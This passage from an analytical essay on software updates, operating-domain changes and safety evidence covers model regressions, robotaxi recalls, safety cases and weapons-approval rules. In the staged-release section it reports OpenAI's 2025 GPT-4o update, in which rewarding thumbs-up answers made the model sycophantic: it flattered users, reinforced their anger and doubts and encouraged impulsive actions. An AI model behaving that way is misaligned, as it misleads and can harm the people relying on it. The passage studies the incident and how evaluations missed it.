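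Neither study measured how far a device had moved from its predicate, so they cannot show whether long chains lead to more recalls. They also provide little evidence about updates. Lee and colleagues sorted 182 recalls into five causes, and four of those causes account for 180 recalls, leaving at most two for changes made after clearance. The FDA found that such changes caused 79% of software recalls in the 1990s. The two results may be compatible, because most of the newer study's categories describe what went wrong for users, such as an incorrect measurement, and an update could have caused many of those problems. Lee and colleagues also left out software updates that manufacturers had not labelled as recalls.

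### Better on average but worse on some cases

Retraining a learned model makes the third premise harder to apply, because one step can improve the model on some cases and damage it on others. Suppose that the company tests two versions of its detector on the same 10,000 images and accuracy rises from 90% to 92%:

| | Version 2 right | Version 2 wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 right | 8,600 | 400 | 9,000 |
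| Version 1 wrong | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Total | 9,200 | 800 | 10,000 |

Version 2 corrects 600 of version 1's 1,000 errors and makes 400 new ones, so half of its 800 errors are regressions. The accuracy figures alone don't show this, since the same rise could come from correcting 200 errors and adding none, or from correcting all 1,000 and adding 800. To count the regressions, testers have to compare the two versions image by image.

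They also have to look at which images' results changed, because a few new misses of children at the kerb could outweigh many corrected misses of distant cyclists.

Regressions can appear even when developers change very little. In 2020 Srivastava and colleagues retrained models on the same data and found regressions caused by the random choices involved in training. They also found that training on large, noisy datasets often produced many more regressions even as accuracy rose.

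Researchers have tried to reduce regressions by changing how the new model learns. Training normally adjusts a model to minimise a "loss", a number that grows with its errors. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) added a second term:

total loss = loss on all cases + λ × loss on cases the old version got right

A larger λ penalizes new errors on those cases more heavily, so training produces fewer of them, but overall accuracy may improve less. In 2021 Yan, Xiong and colleagues instead trained a new image classifier to imitate the old one, with more weight on images that the old one had classified correctly. Regressions fell further when the old model was an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several networks. This averages out some of the random variation from training, but running several networks takes more computing power, which may be limited in a car.

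These methods reduce regressions but don't eliminate them, and they rely on the examples developers have. The company would still need to replay its old recordings before each release. If version 2 made no new errors on the 9,000 images that version 1 got right, the 3/n rule would give an upper limit of one regression in 3,000 such images. That is weak evidence for a fleet whose cars pass thousands of people a day, so the most dangerous situations need separate, much larger test sets.

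### Users who know the old version

Regressions do more harm when people have learned where they can rely on the old version. Suppose a safety driver knows exactly which 1,000 of the 10,000 situations version 1 gets wrong and takes over in all of them, so that driver and detector together make no mistakes. After the update, the driver keeps the same habits, taking over in 600 situations that version 2 would handle correctly and trusting it in 400 that version 1 got right but version 2 gets wrong. Driver and detector together now make 400 mistakes, even though the detector alone is more accurate.

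Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied people who had to decide when to accept an AI's advice. They found that a more accurate update could make the person and AI perform worse together if it made new errors where people had learned to trust the AI. Standard training also failed to produce updates compatible with users' experience in the three high-stakes prediction tasks they examined.

Pilots moving to the 737 MAX had a similar problem. The FAA approved limited training for those already qualified on the 737-800, and the manuals did not mention MCAS. The pilots' experience of the older aircraft was mostly still useful, but it could not prepare them for MCAS, which the older aircraft did not have. Telling users what has changed is an easy precaution, but a developer can warn them only about the regressions it has found.

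### Staged release and rollback

If testing before release cannot find every regression, a company can release a new version to a few users first and go back to the old one if something goes wrong. OpenAI did both in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI has published an unusually detailed account of how its evaluation missed a fault in the update, though ChatGPT was not safety-critical in the way a brake controller or an autopilot is.

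An OpenAI update made a model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, reinforced their anger and doubts, and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. One change rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy.

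OpenAI tested the combined model before release, and the results looked good, but none of the tests that could affect a launch measured sycophancy. A small user trial also went well because users liked the model, as one would expect if it flattered them. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

A staged release can therefore miss even a common fault if nobody measures it. Whether it catches a rare fault also depends on the number of users. Suppose a regression raises the detector's rate of serious misses to 100 per million hours. If the company puts the new version in 2 of its 200 cars for a month, those cars will drive 625 hours in total and have a 6% chance of a serious miss. With 20 cars, the chance is 46%. Starting with two cars protects people from the new fault, but a month without a serious miss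 is almost no evidence that the fault is absent.

The company would learn more by running version 2 silently in all 200 cars while version 1 controls the brakes. Engineers could examine every disagreement between the versions as a possible regression, with no risk to pedestrians from the new version. This test would not reveal how traffic reacts when version 2 is in control, or the faults that both versions share.

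OpenAI rolled back the update quickly. The company finished releasing it on Friday 25 April, softened its effects on Sunday night by changing the model's standing instructions, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours, partly because engineers wanted to avoid introducing new problems. Many people may still have been exposed, since 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

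OpenAI has since said it will treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when measured results look good. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned a trial phase for volunteers. Its account gives no evidence of how well these measures work.

Boeing could not just restore the previous software, because the MAX needed something to counter its tendency to pitch up. The aircraft stayed on the ground for 20 months. The detector would be easier to roll back if the company had kept version 1 and the cars could still run it. But if the company had since fitted new cameras, version 1 would be processing images unlike those its safety record is based on.

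## Robotaxis in new cities and on freeways

Robotaxi companies often change their software and their operating domain at the same time, which makes it hard to tell which change caused a failure. Waymo, the leading American operator, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, carried passengers in driverless cars in five cities in November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). A year later, it did so in 15 metropolitan areas, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026). Between those dates, it opened freeways to its customers and kept releasing new software. US law requires companies to report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), so outsiders can read Waymo's own account of several failures.

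The number of incidents depends on how far the cars drive, what they meet and how they handle it:

incidents = miles driven × hazardous situations per mile × chance of failure in each situation

As with the pedestrian detector, a new domain changes the situations the cars encounter, while a new version changes their chance of failure. Growth adds miles even if the cars drive as before.

The growth of Waymo's fleet alone has a large effect on how often a fault appears. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 vehicles, and a recall in November 2026 covered 4,488. A fault that appeared once a month in the smaller fleet would appear nearly four times a month in the larger one.

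The 2025 recall is also a good example of the fourth premise, that field experience improves the next version. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* reports that Waymo's cars hit chains, gates and similar barriers at low speed at least seven times between 2022 and 2024. Waymo released a correction in November 2024, and every affected car had it by late December, months before the formal recall. For Waymo, a recall is usually a legal notice about a software update, and the cars can keep running.

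### Entering a new city

Waymo and its competitors usually enter a city in stages:

1. **Mapping.** People drive the company's cars around the city to record lanes, kerbs, signs and traffic lights in a detailed map.
2. **Supervised driving.** The software drives while a trained person sits behind the wheel, and engineers look for local conditions that it handles badly.
3. **Driverless testing.** The company removes the human driver, usually with its own employees as the first passengers.
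4. **Limited public service.** Customers can ride within a set area, often without freeways at first, and the company suspends service in bad weather.
5. **Expansion.** The company adds streets, hours, vehicles and types of road.

Waymo also moved onto freeways gradually. Its cars first drove on them with a safety driver, then in Phoenix in 2024 with employees as passengers, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. Public freeway service began in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area on 12 November 2025. IBTimes UK's *Waymo Driverless Taxis Now on Freeways* (2025) reports that the first customers had volunteered to try new features.

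The permitted area can grow much faster than the service. Nine days after the freeway launch, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) extended Waymo's permit to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California. In *Advice Letter 0004*, Waymo asked a second state regulator to approve an updated passenger safety plan for the larger domain. Waymo could then decide how quickly to use the new territory.

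### How Waymo approves a release

In guidelines published in 2025, Waymo described approving a release as a judgment about the risk that would remain if the new version went into service. Reviewers consider hazard analyses, collision-avoidance tests, crash rates predicted from simulated driving, and compliance with traffic law. One benchmark for collision avoidance is a model of a sober, attentive human driver. The guidelines describe Waymo's methods but not the results a release needs for approval.

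According to Waymo's reports to NHTSA, a Field Safety Committee reviews incidents and can order a correction outside the normal release schedule. A Safety Board decides whether to conduct a recall. Waymo validates new software, then releases it to the fleet in stages.

Waymo also sets an "approved scope of operation" separately from the software. It can stop cars from using certain roads or driving in certain weather by changing maps and operating rules. The company can therefore narrow the domain in a day, while correcting the software may take weeks.

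### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In autumn 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a media report that a Waymo had pulled out of a side street and passed in front of a stopped school bus. Waymo found that its cars were passing stopped buses more often, and in October its engineers traced many of these incidents to a new release.

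NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation. The software had long included features to keep the car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The older features then made it drive on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

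The third premise failed here because the step was too large for testers to find its fault. The change to the predictions probably looked unrelated to the school bus rule, and the feature that moved the car had not changed. Engineers could have found the problem before release only by testing the changed predictions and that feature together in front of a stopped bus.

The new version is the best explanation for these incidents, because Waymo's engineers identified how the fault worked and Waymo told NHTSA that the behaviour had appeared only with the August release. The release date is weaker evidence than it seems. Waymo deployed the new version widely in mid-September, soon after schools had reopened, so its cars would have met many more school buses than in July even with the old software. To separate the effect of the new software from that of the extra buses, Waymo would need to count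 illegal passes per bus encountered, or replay the autumn's encounters with the previous release.

Field monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. The Field Safety Committee ordered a correction on 30 October, and all 3,067 affected cars had it by 17 November. Police issued 12 citations over this fault, but no car hit anyone. Waymo's report does not mention returning to the release in use before 20 August. Doing so might have stopped the behaviour sooner, but would also have removed any improvements made since.

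The correction may not have been enough. In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the update had failed, and most of the violations under review had happened after Waymo deployed it, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The update could still have reduced the rate of violations, because the corrected software had been in use for a year and the faulty release for about two months. For example, if there were 12 violations in those two months and 24 in the following year, two-thirds would have come after the correction even though the monthly rate fell from six to two.

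Even at a lower rate, cars would still be passing stopped buses. The correction might not have removed the original fault, a later release might have reintroduced it, or the cars might have a different fault. Investigators could distinguish between these explanations if Waymo gave them the software version and a recording for every violation, along with the number of stopped buses its cars had encountered.

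### Flooded roads in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The flood swept it away. FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* reports that two flash-flood warnings were in force in the area that day.

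Nobody was hurt, but the same decision with a passenger on board could have been fatal. The car's perception had worked well enough, but the software responded incorrectly to what it detected, particularly on faster roads.

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles with the fifth and sixth generations of its driving system, some dating from March 2022, and did not blame a particular release. San Antonio was not among the five cities where Waymo had carried passengers the previous November. These facts suggest that an old weakness had gone unnoticed until the cars encountered flash floods on fast roads, much as Ariane 4's software had contained an error that only Ariane 5's trajectory could trigger.

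Waymo first responded by narrowing the domain. On the day of the incident, it restricted driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on high-speed roads. It also temporarily suspended service in the city, according to Transport Topics (2026). A similar quick restriction would have protected the barracks at Dhahran.

Restrictions like these depend on someone predicting where water will collect. By mid-November 2026 Waymo had also paused service in San Francisco after robotaxis got stuck on flooded streets, according to an Engadget report linked in Binkowski's *Waymo Doesn’t Do Freeways, Can’t Drive In The Rain* (2026). San Francisco is one of the places Waymo knows best, so flooding is a hazard in familiar cities as well as new ones. Deep water effectively turns a familiar street into a new domain, even though the map hasn't changed.

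Waymo could test whether a recent software version caused the failure by replaying the San Antonio recording with releases from earlier years. If those earlier releases all drove into the water too, the recent versions did not introduce the problem. Waymo could then compare how many flooded roads its cars approached in each city to see how much of the risk came from moving to Texas.

### Why freeways are different

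Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master" in Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. Freeways lack the pedestrians, crossings and oncoming traffic of city streets, but Waymo's staff told the same reporter that freeway crashes are more severe and that construction and police activity can also be different there. Construction zones and a police operation later led California to ban the cars from its freeways.

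Speed makes mistakes harder to correct. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so it is about eight times as long at 70 mph as at 25 mph. Waymo's cars can ask remote staff for help when a situation is confusing, but Andrew Hawkins of The Verge pointed out in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026) that the delay in getting an answer becomes a serious problem at freeway speeds. During a three-second delay, a car would travel 34 metres at 25 mph and 94 metres at 70 mph.

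A robotaxi on a city street can usually stop when its software is uncertain. Stopping in a live freeway lane is dangerous, so the software has to compare the risk of stopping with the risk of continuing. It often made the wrong choice in the failures of 2026.

### Closed freeway lanes

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) is the main record of the first failures. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) and Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?* describe the later filing, and *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports the state's decision.

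| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars in Phoenix drive past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has made operational changes. |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the Bay Area drive between cones into lanes closed for construction. Waymo restricts freeway driving again the next day. |
| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall, which covers 3,871 vehicles. |
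| 16–29 June | All driverless cars receive new software. Waymo begins to resume freeway driving on 25 June. |
| 1 October–6 November | Waymo cars enter closed freeway lanes eight more times. |
| 6 November | Waymo tightens its operating limits to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter lanes that cones mark as closed. |
| 11 November | California bans Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo stops commercial freeway rides everywhere. |
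| 19 November | Waymo files a recall covering 4,488 vehicles, with the remedy still in development. |

None of the entries into construction zones reported in the autumn caused a collision or an injury, but they could still frighten passengers. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, Elliot Slade, who was in a Waymo with his fiancée in May, said he thought they were going to die when the car sped up with lights, construction signs and police ahead.

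California's DMV called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety". It cited three cars that entered an active construction zone on 5 November, apparently a separate incident from the one four days later, and a Waymo that tried to pass highway patrol cars running a traffic break on 6 November. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that police run a traffic break by weaving slowly across all the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind them. They may be doing this so that debris can be cleared or a crash dealt with ahead, so a car that gets past could reach people standing in the road.

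Waymo filed a second recall the same day over junctions where police direct traffic by hand. The recall followed a collision in which a Waymo had been obeying an officer's directions until something briefly blocked the officer from view. The cars therefore had trouble responding to human signals off freeways as well, though they would rarely have met one kind of signal, the traffic break, on city streets.

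Waymo's cars were still off freeways at the end of November, according to Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026). The company was still testing there with trained people behind the wheel, but California's order bars driverless testing and passenger service. The state will lift the ban only when Waymo shows that its corrections work.

### Version, domain or exposure?

The new domain best explains the failures of April and May. They began about five months after public freeway service started and involved closed ramps and coned-off lanes at high speed. The June recall covered every fifth-generation car capable of driverless freeway driving. Waymo didn't identify a release that introduced the fault, though it had done so for the school bus failures. It said the system had failed to recognise construction zones or had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway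 hazards.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, has suggested that a software change is also responsible. According to Clubic, he told The Verge that Waymo's cars had begun to mishandle subtle details, such as a gap between two cones, since the company adopted "end-to-end" AI, which learns to drive from examples instead of following rules that engineers write.

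If Koopman is right, an older version with a written rule about cones might have stayed out of the closed lanes. His explanation fits how other learned models have behaved under changed conditions, but Waymo has not confirmed it. His explanation and the one based on domain could both be true. A learned model might handle cones well on streets where it had thousands of training examples, and badly on freeways where it had few.

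The autumn incidents are harder to explain. Waymo had given every car new software, which should have made the cars better at recognising construction zones than in May. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that the company had also expanded its service across Sacramento, the Bay Area and San Diego in August. The recalled fleet was 16% larger than in June, which is too small an increase to matter much alone. Each car may also have driven many more freeway miles, but Waymo's filings do not give that mileage.

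The number of entries also overstates the number of separate failures. The 13 cars that entered closed roads in April and May did so on only three dates, with five on one day and seven on another. Unlike human drivers, who misread cones independently of one another, cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same closure, so one confusing closure can affect a whole fleet. A company could respond by keeping all its cars away from a place as soon as the first one makes a mistake there.

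Waymo could look for the cause by replaying the 24 recorded entries from spring and autumn with every release since before the freeway launch. If the older releases stayed out of the closed lanes, a later release introduced the problem. If every release entered them, the software had never been able to handle such closures, and the move to freeways revealed this. Waymo should also count the closures its cars approached each month. If that number grew while the failure rate stayed steady, it would suggest that failures increased because the cars met more closures.

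The same recordings would be a useful regression test but weak evidence that the problem was fixed. Even if a new version passed all 24, its true failure rate could still be as high as about one closure in eight by the 3/n rule, assuming the closures are independent. For stronger evidence, Waymo would need to test the new version on many new closures, including some in cities that weren't in the training data.

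In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman argues that Waymo's repeated quick corrections are part of the problem. He says the company kept operating after early corrections for floods, school buses and construction zones, and that further incidents followed each time. He thinks a company that put safety first would have investigated urgently after the first closed-ramp incident on 11 April, eight days before five more cars drove into closed zones.

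His criticism concerns the second and fourth premises together. Waymo learned from each incident and released changes, but the pressure to keep the service running limited how long it could spend checking them. The entries on 9 November, three days after Waymo tightened its limits, are the clearest example. If Waymo had taken the cars off freeways after the first incident, it would have lost rides and revenue but had time for a proper evaluation.

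### The overall crash record

Waymo's crash record looks far better than its recalls might suggest. By November 2026, the company claimed 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed crash reports one by one and found that fault was mixed or unclear in only a few, and that other road users were responsible for many of the rest.

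The most detailed peer-reviewed comparison appeared in Traffic Injury Prevention in 2025. Kusano and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They adjusted the human figures towards the districts where Waymo drove most, to make the driving conditions more similar. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions. They also had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury, but these were so rare that the plausible range is 39% to 99%.

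A study with the insurer Swiss Re found a similar result in liability claims. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's vehicles had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles. Claims are a useful check because they do not depend on how police or companies describe a crash, though Waymo employees worked on this study too.

These results are strong evidence about city streets like those Waymo already used, but they provide little evidence about freeways, which Kusano and colleagues left out. Even if the total included freeways, a weakness there could be hard to see. Suppose Waymo has 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers on streets, freeways make up 5% of its miles, and its serious-crash rate on freeways is five times its rate on streets. If the human rate is the same on both, Waymo would have 94% fewer serious crashes overall, which looks almost as good as its result on streets.

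In a new city, too, a robotaxi company's first million miles without a serious crash are weak evidence of safety, since human drivers who average one every 5 million miles would drive a million miles without one 82% of the time. The company's confidence still rests mainly on its record elsewhere.

Crash records also leave out most near misses. The reported closed-lane entries in autumn 2026 added no crashes to Waymo's record, although construction workers might have been in the lanes. Measuring entries per closure would have revealed the danger sooner than counting injuries. Fewer crashes on streets are still a benefit, but the closed-lane entries are a reason to restrict the cars on freeways while leaving the street service open, as California did.

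### Tesla's claim to one system for everywhere

Tesla has made the strongest commercial claim that one driving system can work almost anywhere. Its system relies on cameras and a neural network trained on recordings from customers' cars, instead of combining cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. The system does not depend on a detailed map of each city, so Tesla argues that it can expand faster than Waymo.

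Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, claimed in August 2025 that disagreement between Waymo's sensors increased risk. "That's why Waymos can't drive on highways," he said, according to IBTimes UK. Waymo opened its freeway service three months later. It blamed the cars' failures on freeways on poor recognition of construction zones and on prioritizing hazards wrongly. Neither explanation supports Musk's theory, though Waymo's account is too short to rule it out.

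Tesla has expanded less uniformly than its claim implies. When it began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, it limited the service to part of the city and put an employee in the front passenger seat to intervene. It later ran some cars without one. Tesla withheld the descriptions from its federal reports of early crashes there, so outsiders could not tell what had happened or compare the cars' mistakes with Waymo's.

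In China, Tesla released a version of its city driving software in February 2025, but a human driver had to supervise it. Musk had told investors that Chinese rules prevented the company from exporting video for training, so it used internet videos of Chinese streets. He said bus lanes were particularly difficult because their hours vary. Drivers soon posted recordings of cars using bus and bicycle lanes incorrectly. These recordings are anecdotes and don't provide an error rate, but the training on Chinese streets shows that Tesla adapted its system for China rather than moving the American one unchanged.

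Tesla also sought approval for its supervised system from the Dutch vehicle authority as a route into Europe. A supervising driver who takes over in time prevents a crash that the software might have caused, so a low crash rate in several countries would reflect the software and its drivers together. It would show that people can use the system in many places, but not that the system could drive there alone.

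Tesla could support its claim with driverless results from each city, including miles driven and near misses, broken down by software version and road type. If one unchanged version performed equally well in cities absent from its training data, that would be good evidence that it generalises. If Tesla had to retrain the system for each city, each expansion would also involve a new version, which would need its own evaluation.

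## Safety cases and the rules on when a change needs fresh approval

A company that retrains its driving system for each new city has to decide which of its earlier evidence still applies and which tests to repeat. A safety case helps with that decision by setting out a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated operating domain. Regulators similarly have to decide whether an existing approval still applies. Some of their rules apply mainly to changes in the product, while others also cover changes in how or where it is used.

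### How a safety case is built

British nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms and military equipment all operate under safety cases. A case for version 1 of the pedestrian detector could start with this claim: "Version 1 is acceptably safe as the trigger for emergency braking on dry daytime streets in this city, at up to 25 mph." No single test can prove that, so the argument divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support:

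1. Engineers have identified the ways in which the detector could contribute to a collision on these streets.
2. If the detector finds a person 20 metres ahead, the car can stop in time.
3. The detector finds people at 20 metres often enough.
4. The car recognises when it has left the approved conditions, and hands control to the driver.

The evidence would be a hazard analysis for the first claim, braking trials for the second, tests on labelled images for the third and trials of the car's monitoring software for the fourth. The context is "dry daytime streets in this city, at up to 25 mph", and each smaller claim depends on it.

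The second claim shows why. A car travelling at speed v, with a delay t before the brakes act and a deceleration a, stops in a distance of

vt + v² / 2a

A car travelling at 25 mph (11.2 metres per second) stops in 14.5 metres if it starts braking after half a second and decelerates at 7 metres per second squared, which is typical of hard braking on a dry road. Detecting a person at 20 metres therefore leaves a reasonable margin. On packed snow, the deceleration might be only 2 metres per second squared, and the car would need 37 metres to stop. It would hit a person 20 metres away at about 18 mph, even if the detector worked perfectly.

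Many engineers draw safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation, which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. In these diagrams, context has its own symbol, with lines to the claims that rely on it. If the company removes "dry" from the context, a reviewer can follow the lines to see which claims need new evidence.

### Retraining the detector, then taking it into snow

Suppose the company retrains the detector to find people behind parked cars and keeps the resulting version 2 on the same streets. Alternatively, it leaves version 1 alone and wants to run it on snowy roads. The two plans affect different parts of the case:

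| Part of the case | Version 2 on the same streets | Version 1 on snowy roads |
|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | Keep | Rewrite to include snow |
| Hazards | Check for new kinds of error | Repeat, since people may walk in the road where snow blocks the pavement |
| Stopping distance | Keep, if version 2 runs as fast as version 1 | Repeat the braking trials |
| Detection | Repeat the image tests and compare the versions image by image | Collect and label images of snowy roads, then test at a longer distance |
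| Monitoring software | Repeat the trials if it uses the detector's output | Redesign, because it hands control back when it snows |
| Two years of records | Count only what engineers can show has carried over | Count very little |

Retraining leaves most of the argument intact but replaces the evidence for its most important claim, whereas driving in snow changes the argument itself. The company could narrow the domain in another way by lowering the speed limit to 18 mph, at which a car can just stop within 20 metres on packed snow. That would restore the second claim, but the company would still have to find out whether the detector can identify people against a white background.

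The monitoring software also makes it hard to describe this as moving an unchanged system. Version 1 is safe in snow today because the monitoring software stops the car from relying on it there. To use version 1 in snow, the company would have to remove that safeguard, much as the makers of the Therac-25 removed the hardware that had made an old software fault harmless.

### Guidance for learned models

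In 2021 Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned model. In its six stages, engineers define the model's role in the larger system, set its safety requirements, justify the data, justify the training, verify the model, and then check that it works once installed. Each stage produces evidence and a section of the argument. The data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced with respect to the operating domain, and verification must use data that the developers did not use in training.

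Retraining usually sends engineers back to the third or fourth stage, whereas a move into snow sends them back to the first or second, and they have to redo everything after that. The York method therefore gives some support to the first premise, that past evidence carries over better to a new version than to a new domain. But it also has engineers verify the trained model afresh each time, so version 2's resemblance to version 1 does not by itself count towards verification.

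Borg and colleagues used this method to write a complete public safety case for SMIRK, an experimental emergency braking system that detects pedestrians. They severely limited its operating domain and tested it in a simulator. Their work shows that engineers can carry out the whole method, but simulator tests can't establish that such a case would be valid on real streets.

York's broader guidance for autonomous systems covers the vehicle around the model, including what happens when the vehicle leaves its approved conditions. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that Koopman helped to write, also requires a safety case for the whole product. It lists topics that developers must address or explain why they left out, and it requires an independent assessment of the safety case. It prescribes few particular tests and sets no pass mark.

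UL 4600 also calls for developers to define safety performance indicators, which are measurements that can show that a claim in the safety case is false. Suppose the company claims that its detector is involved in no more than one near miss per 10,000 hours. Its 200 cars drive 62,500 hours a month, so they should average at most about six near misses a month. If the claim were true, a month with 15 or more would occur only about once in 500 months. After such a month, the company would have to treat the claim as false and revise the case, even if nobody had been hurt. An indicator of this kind can also count events like Waymo's entries into closed freeway lanes.

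The templates that Bloomfield and colleagues published in 2021 include one for systems that adapt and change over time, and others for "defeaters", which are reasons an argument might be wrong. Their advice on updates, such as phased release and some road testing of every version, fits the first template. A defeater for version 2 might be "retraining has made the detector worse at finding children". The developers have to answer it with evidence before relying on the old argument again.

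Denney, Pai and Habli went further in 2015 and proposed "dynamic" safety cases, which engineers keep up to date while the system is in use. Engineers would link the assumptions in a case to operating data, watch for changes, work out which claims are affected, and respond. The earlier estimate of about 2 detector failures per million hours was based on the assumption that people step out from behind parked vans during 0.1% of driving time. If the cars' logs showed that the share had risen to 1%, the expected rate would be 11 per million hours, and an engineer watching that assumption could restrict the cars before collisions revealed the problem. A dynamic case would help when conditions change around an unchanged system, which a review tied to releases could miss, but not with a hazard that nobody had written down as an assumption.

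### Cases written to confirm a decision

Leveson, a software safety specialist, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and may overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. The pressure to do this is greatest when the company has already built the system and wants to sell it.

The best-known example is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a large patrol aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Contractors had recently completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet, although roughly 40% of the hazards in it were still marked as open. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led an independent review, concluded in 2009 that a careful case would have found the danger. He thought the people involved had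 assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and that the safety case had become a paperwork exercise.

The Nimrod's record was a poor guide partly because the aircraft had changed. Haddon-Cave traced the fire risk to three design decisions: fitting a duct for very hot air in about 1969, extending the hot-air system in about 1979, and adding permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989. Together, these allowed leaking fuel to reach a surface hot enough to ignite it. Neither the aircraft's maturity nor the fact that it had changed in small steps was good evidence that it was safe.

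Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases, but he recommended calling them "risk cases" to discourage the assumption of safety, and making them shorter and easier for the people who run the system to use. Other supporters reply to Leveson that defeaters address the bias directly, because reviewers can ask what would prove the argument wrong and whether anyone has looked for it. Leveson prefers to start with a hazard analysis, in which engineers try to show how the system could cause harm. The two positions overlap, since a competent safety case contains such an analysis.

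These replies describe how a good safety case should work, but there is little evidence on how often real cases work that way or whether they reduce accidents. The usefulness of defeaters also depends on who writes them, because a company's own engineers may choose objections they already know how to answer. An outside assessor can do better, but only with access to the test data and the power to delay a release. An assessor without that power would be in much the same position as the testers who found Patriot's faults and then saw similar ones recur.

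### The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires senior approval for many weapons that can select and attack targets without further human involvement. Three senior officials must approve a weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. A modified version of an approved weapon needs both approvals again if any of the following differs so substantially that the weapon falls outside the original approval:

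- the system's algorithms
- its intended missions
- its intended operational environments
- its intended targets
- the countermeasures that an enemy is expected to use

This list covers changes of domain unusually well. It would include, for example, the Russian jamming that defeated Skydio's drones and a move from desert to snow. But the sentence applies to "modified versions" of approved weapons, and a parallel clause refers to a "variant". If a commander sends an approved weapon to a new region unaltered, there may be no modified version to review. Officials could decide that a new intended environment is itself a modification, but the wording does not require this.

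Other parts of the Department of Defense directive deal with unchanged weapons less directly. Commanders must use weapons in ways consistent with their design, testing and approval, so using one well outside its tested conditions could break this requirement. The armed services must also monitor for changes in the operational environment that call for more testing. These duties might have helped at Dhahran, but they depend on someone noticing the change.

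The senior review also has large exemptions. It does not apply to semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. It also does not apply to supervised weapons that engage objects such as missiles to defend occupied bases, or crewed vehicles and ships, against sudden or massed attacks. Patriot and Phalanx would probably be exempt when used this way, in which case moving Phalanx from ships to land bases would not have required a senior review. Exempt weapons still need realistic testing, and the directive calls for further tests after any later change, to check that critical safety features have not deteriorated.

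Some of those tests concern "operating states", such as standby or ready to fire. Testers may have to repeat a full operational test if a change alters how the weapon can move between these states. Such a test could have exposed the danger in the standby order that led to the loss of the F/A-18, but that order changed only the crews' procedure.

The service that wants the weapon is usually the first to judge whether a difference is substantial, because it submits the request for review. It can ask a working group of Pentagon officials for advice. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

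### The order to rewrite it

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), a critical account by the privacy group EPIC, dates the order to 5 June, which put the deadline at 3 September.

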